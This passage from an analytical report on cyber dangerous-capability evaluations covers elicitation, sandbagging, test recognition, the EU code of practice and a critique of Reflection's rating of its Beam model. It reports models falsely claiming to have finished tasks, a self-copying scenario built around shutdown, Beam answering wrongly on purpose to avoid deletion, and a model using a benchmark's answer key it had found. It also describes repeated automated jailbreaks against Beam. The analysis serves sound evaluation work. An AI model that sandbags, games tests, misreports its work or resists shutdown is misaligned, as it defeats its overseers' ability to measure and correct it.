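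The template also assumes some claims of completeness without evidence, including the claim that the developer has identified every important reason for a falsely low score. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could give each claim a probability. If a case depended on six independent claims and the developer were 95% confident in each, its confidence that all six were true would be only about 74%.

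### Refusals, weak elicitation and test recognition

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its instructions and tools or training it further. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating this on practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further effort brings little gain. Less effort is acceptable if the concern is an amateur attacker. A state with a private database of vulnerabilities could train a model on better material than the evaluators have, so the threshold for such attackers should include a margin for ability that the test missed.

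Refusals also lower scores, and evaluators can miss them because models don't always refuse openly. In the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Others noticed they were in a simulation and then declined to continue, or skipped the parts that seemed ethically dubious. An automatic grader would record all of these as failures.

A model can also score zero because it never notices the opportunity being tested. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a scenario in which a shutdown will interrupt a model's job, and the test measures whether the model copies itself elsewhere without permission. Several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero because they didn't realise that the shutdown would cut their work short. Their scores provide little evidence about what they would have done if they had realised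 it.

A model that recognises a test could hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Reflection has since tested a monitor for sandbagging by telling models that having advanced knowledge would get them deleted. One model, Beam, gave deliberately wrong answers often enough for Reflection to measure the monitor's accuracy, which was high. The prompt gave Beam an unusually direct motive, so this doesn't show that it sandbags in ordinary evaluations.

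Models can recognise tests without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of a model's internal activity that found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognition alone doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research offers stronger evidence of a change in behaviour, because suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour.

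Vishwarupe and colleagues classify safety claims by how well they hold when test conditions differ from real use. A claim that the model can do something under the test conditions still holds. An estimate of how often it does something becomes less certain. A claim that its rate is below a limit may turn out to be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

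More runs of the same test can't correct this error, because they only measure the 5% more precisely. Evaluators need to run the same tasks in a setting that looks like ordinary use and compare the results. This is hard to do safely for hacking, since the most convincing setting would be a real company's network.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

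Goemans and colleagues suggest countering sandbagging with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of successful work. If a model's score jumps after training on a few good solutions, it probably had the ability already. If the score doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the examples may have been poor or the training may not have carried over to new tasks.

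### The EU's code and the industry's advice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses many of these problems in general terms. It asks developers who sign it to evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Developers can demonstrate it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, detailed inspection of what the model did, and measures to prevent the model from evading oversight. External validity means that the result can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can support it by recording how the test differs from the real world and using varied test environments.

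The code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Its definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer that tested only a version that refuses would leave out part of what the code covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of likely misusers. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that they must have independent outsiders assess the model unless it has already been shown to be comparably safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

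These definitions require much more than coverage of a taxonomy, but they don't specify how large a sample is enough. Fourteen failures might satisfy one reader, while another might want the several hundred random tasks needed to bring the upper bound below 1%. Signing the code is also voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the law in other ways, and that enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

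AI evaluations in general are far from reproducible. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that, for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of these are ordinary benchmarks. Dangerous capability evaluations are often even harder for outsiders to check because the tasks are secret.

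In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to base decisions about thresholds on several kinds of evaluation, because one result is unlikely to be enough, though it says the precise combination needed is still unclear. It lists five abilities as strong indicators: planning attacks, discovering unknown flaws, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges or moving through a network, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. A company should ask whether the model does these significantly better than other available resources.

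Several tests are better than one only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if the model's habit of refusing causes every miss, all three miss it 20% of the time. Giving the model the same poor tools in each test can also make the tests fail together, however many categories they cover.

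In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize many cyber thresholds for relying only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose Bayesian networks, which represent a risk as linked variables, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. These networks can include shared causes of error and can be updated with new evidence.

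In a made-up example, a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and assumes that a harmless model would certainly fail the test. The model fails. If a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, the chance that this one is dangerous drops to 4%. If elicitation was so weak that a dangerous model would fail 80% of the time, the chance drops only to 26%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the committee needs to estimate how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

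### Reflection's rating of Beam

AISI could support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra with successes on a single hard range, because the rating means that an ability is present. Reflection made the opposite kind of claim in November 2026, when it rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", which it defines as not materially shifting the balance between attackers and defenders or expanding the threats that comparable open-weight models already create.

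Reflection tested Beam on 50 private challenges from Irregular. Forty test single skills, and ten are long CyScenarioBench scenarios. Beam could run up to 1,000 commands on each challenge. It solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and some of the 14 hard ones, but not the single expert one. The two best open models solved 31 of the 50. Reflection writes that the long scenarios remained "mostly unsolved". In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam averaged 43% to 60% on short tasks, depending on the category, and completed no long scenarios.

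The results are good evidence that Beam is worse at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 59% of the time on CyScenarioBench. A model that good would almost never fail ten scenarios in a row. The results are weaker evidence that Beam can't carry out long attacks. Even if the ten scenarios Beam failed were a random sample of realistic attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share it could complete would be 26%.

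Beam's pattern of successes also suggests that something other than ability lowered its score. Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but failed five easy ones, while most of the models Reflection compared solved all or nearly all the easy ones. The difficulty ratings may not suit AI models, or Beam may have refused some tasks or had trouble with the software around it. Reflection acknowledges that it hadn't tuned this software for cybersecurity and that a better version would probably raise the scores, but it thinks the gap between Beam and an autonomous attacker is too wide for this to change the conclusion. It doesn't report how often Beam refused these tasks. Reading the logs of the five easy failures would be a quick way to find out why Beam failed them.

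Refusals could also distort comparisons with other models. In Reflection's own safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 71.7% for GLM-5.2 and 36.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If hacking challenges trigger some of the same refusals, Beam would look less capable than equally skilled models. Reflection measured how often Beam mentions being tested and found mostly normal levels, but it measured this on its safety tests, not on the hacking challenges.

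The test with the broadest ATT&CK coverage in the report measures whether Beam is willing to help with an attack, not whether it can carry one out. The security company Gray Swan wrote 100 scenarios that, according to Reflection, span 163 techniques in 19 tactics, including tactics for industrial systems. That is far more of the catalogue than the 50 challenges cover. An automated attacker tried up to 200 times per scenario to get Beam to provide harmful information in text. Individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could succeed in most scenarios. Beam's refusals would therefore not stop a determined attacker, so a hacking score lowered by refusals would understate the risk.

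Reflection acknowledges that the 50 challenges don't test keeping access to a compromised system, finding unknown flaws at scale or attacking well-defended real targets. Those gaps include much of what the Frontier Model Forum considers most telling. The "Limited" rating is defensible as a comparison with other open models on the tasks tested, although it also depends on Reflection's judgement that open release helps defenders. Showing that Beam lacks dangerous abilities would require better elicitation and tests of the missing skills.

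Irregular limited its conclusion to Beam "in its tested form". For a model that stays on a company's servers, the tested form can be close to what attackers get. But Reflection has published Beam's weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, so an attacker can train away its refusals, train it on examples of successful hacking and give it better tools. Testing a version with those changes before release would have given Reflection much stronger grounds for its rating.
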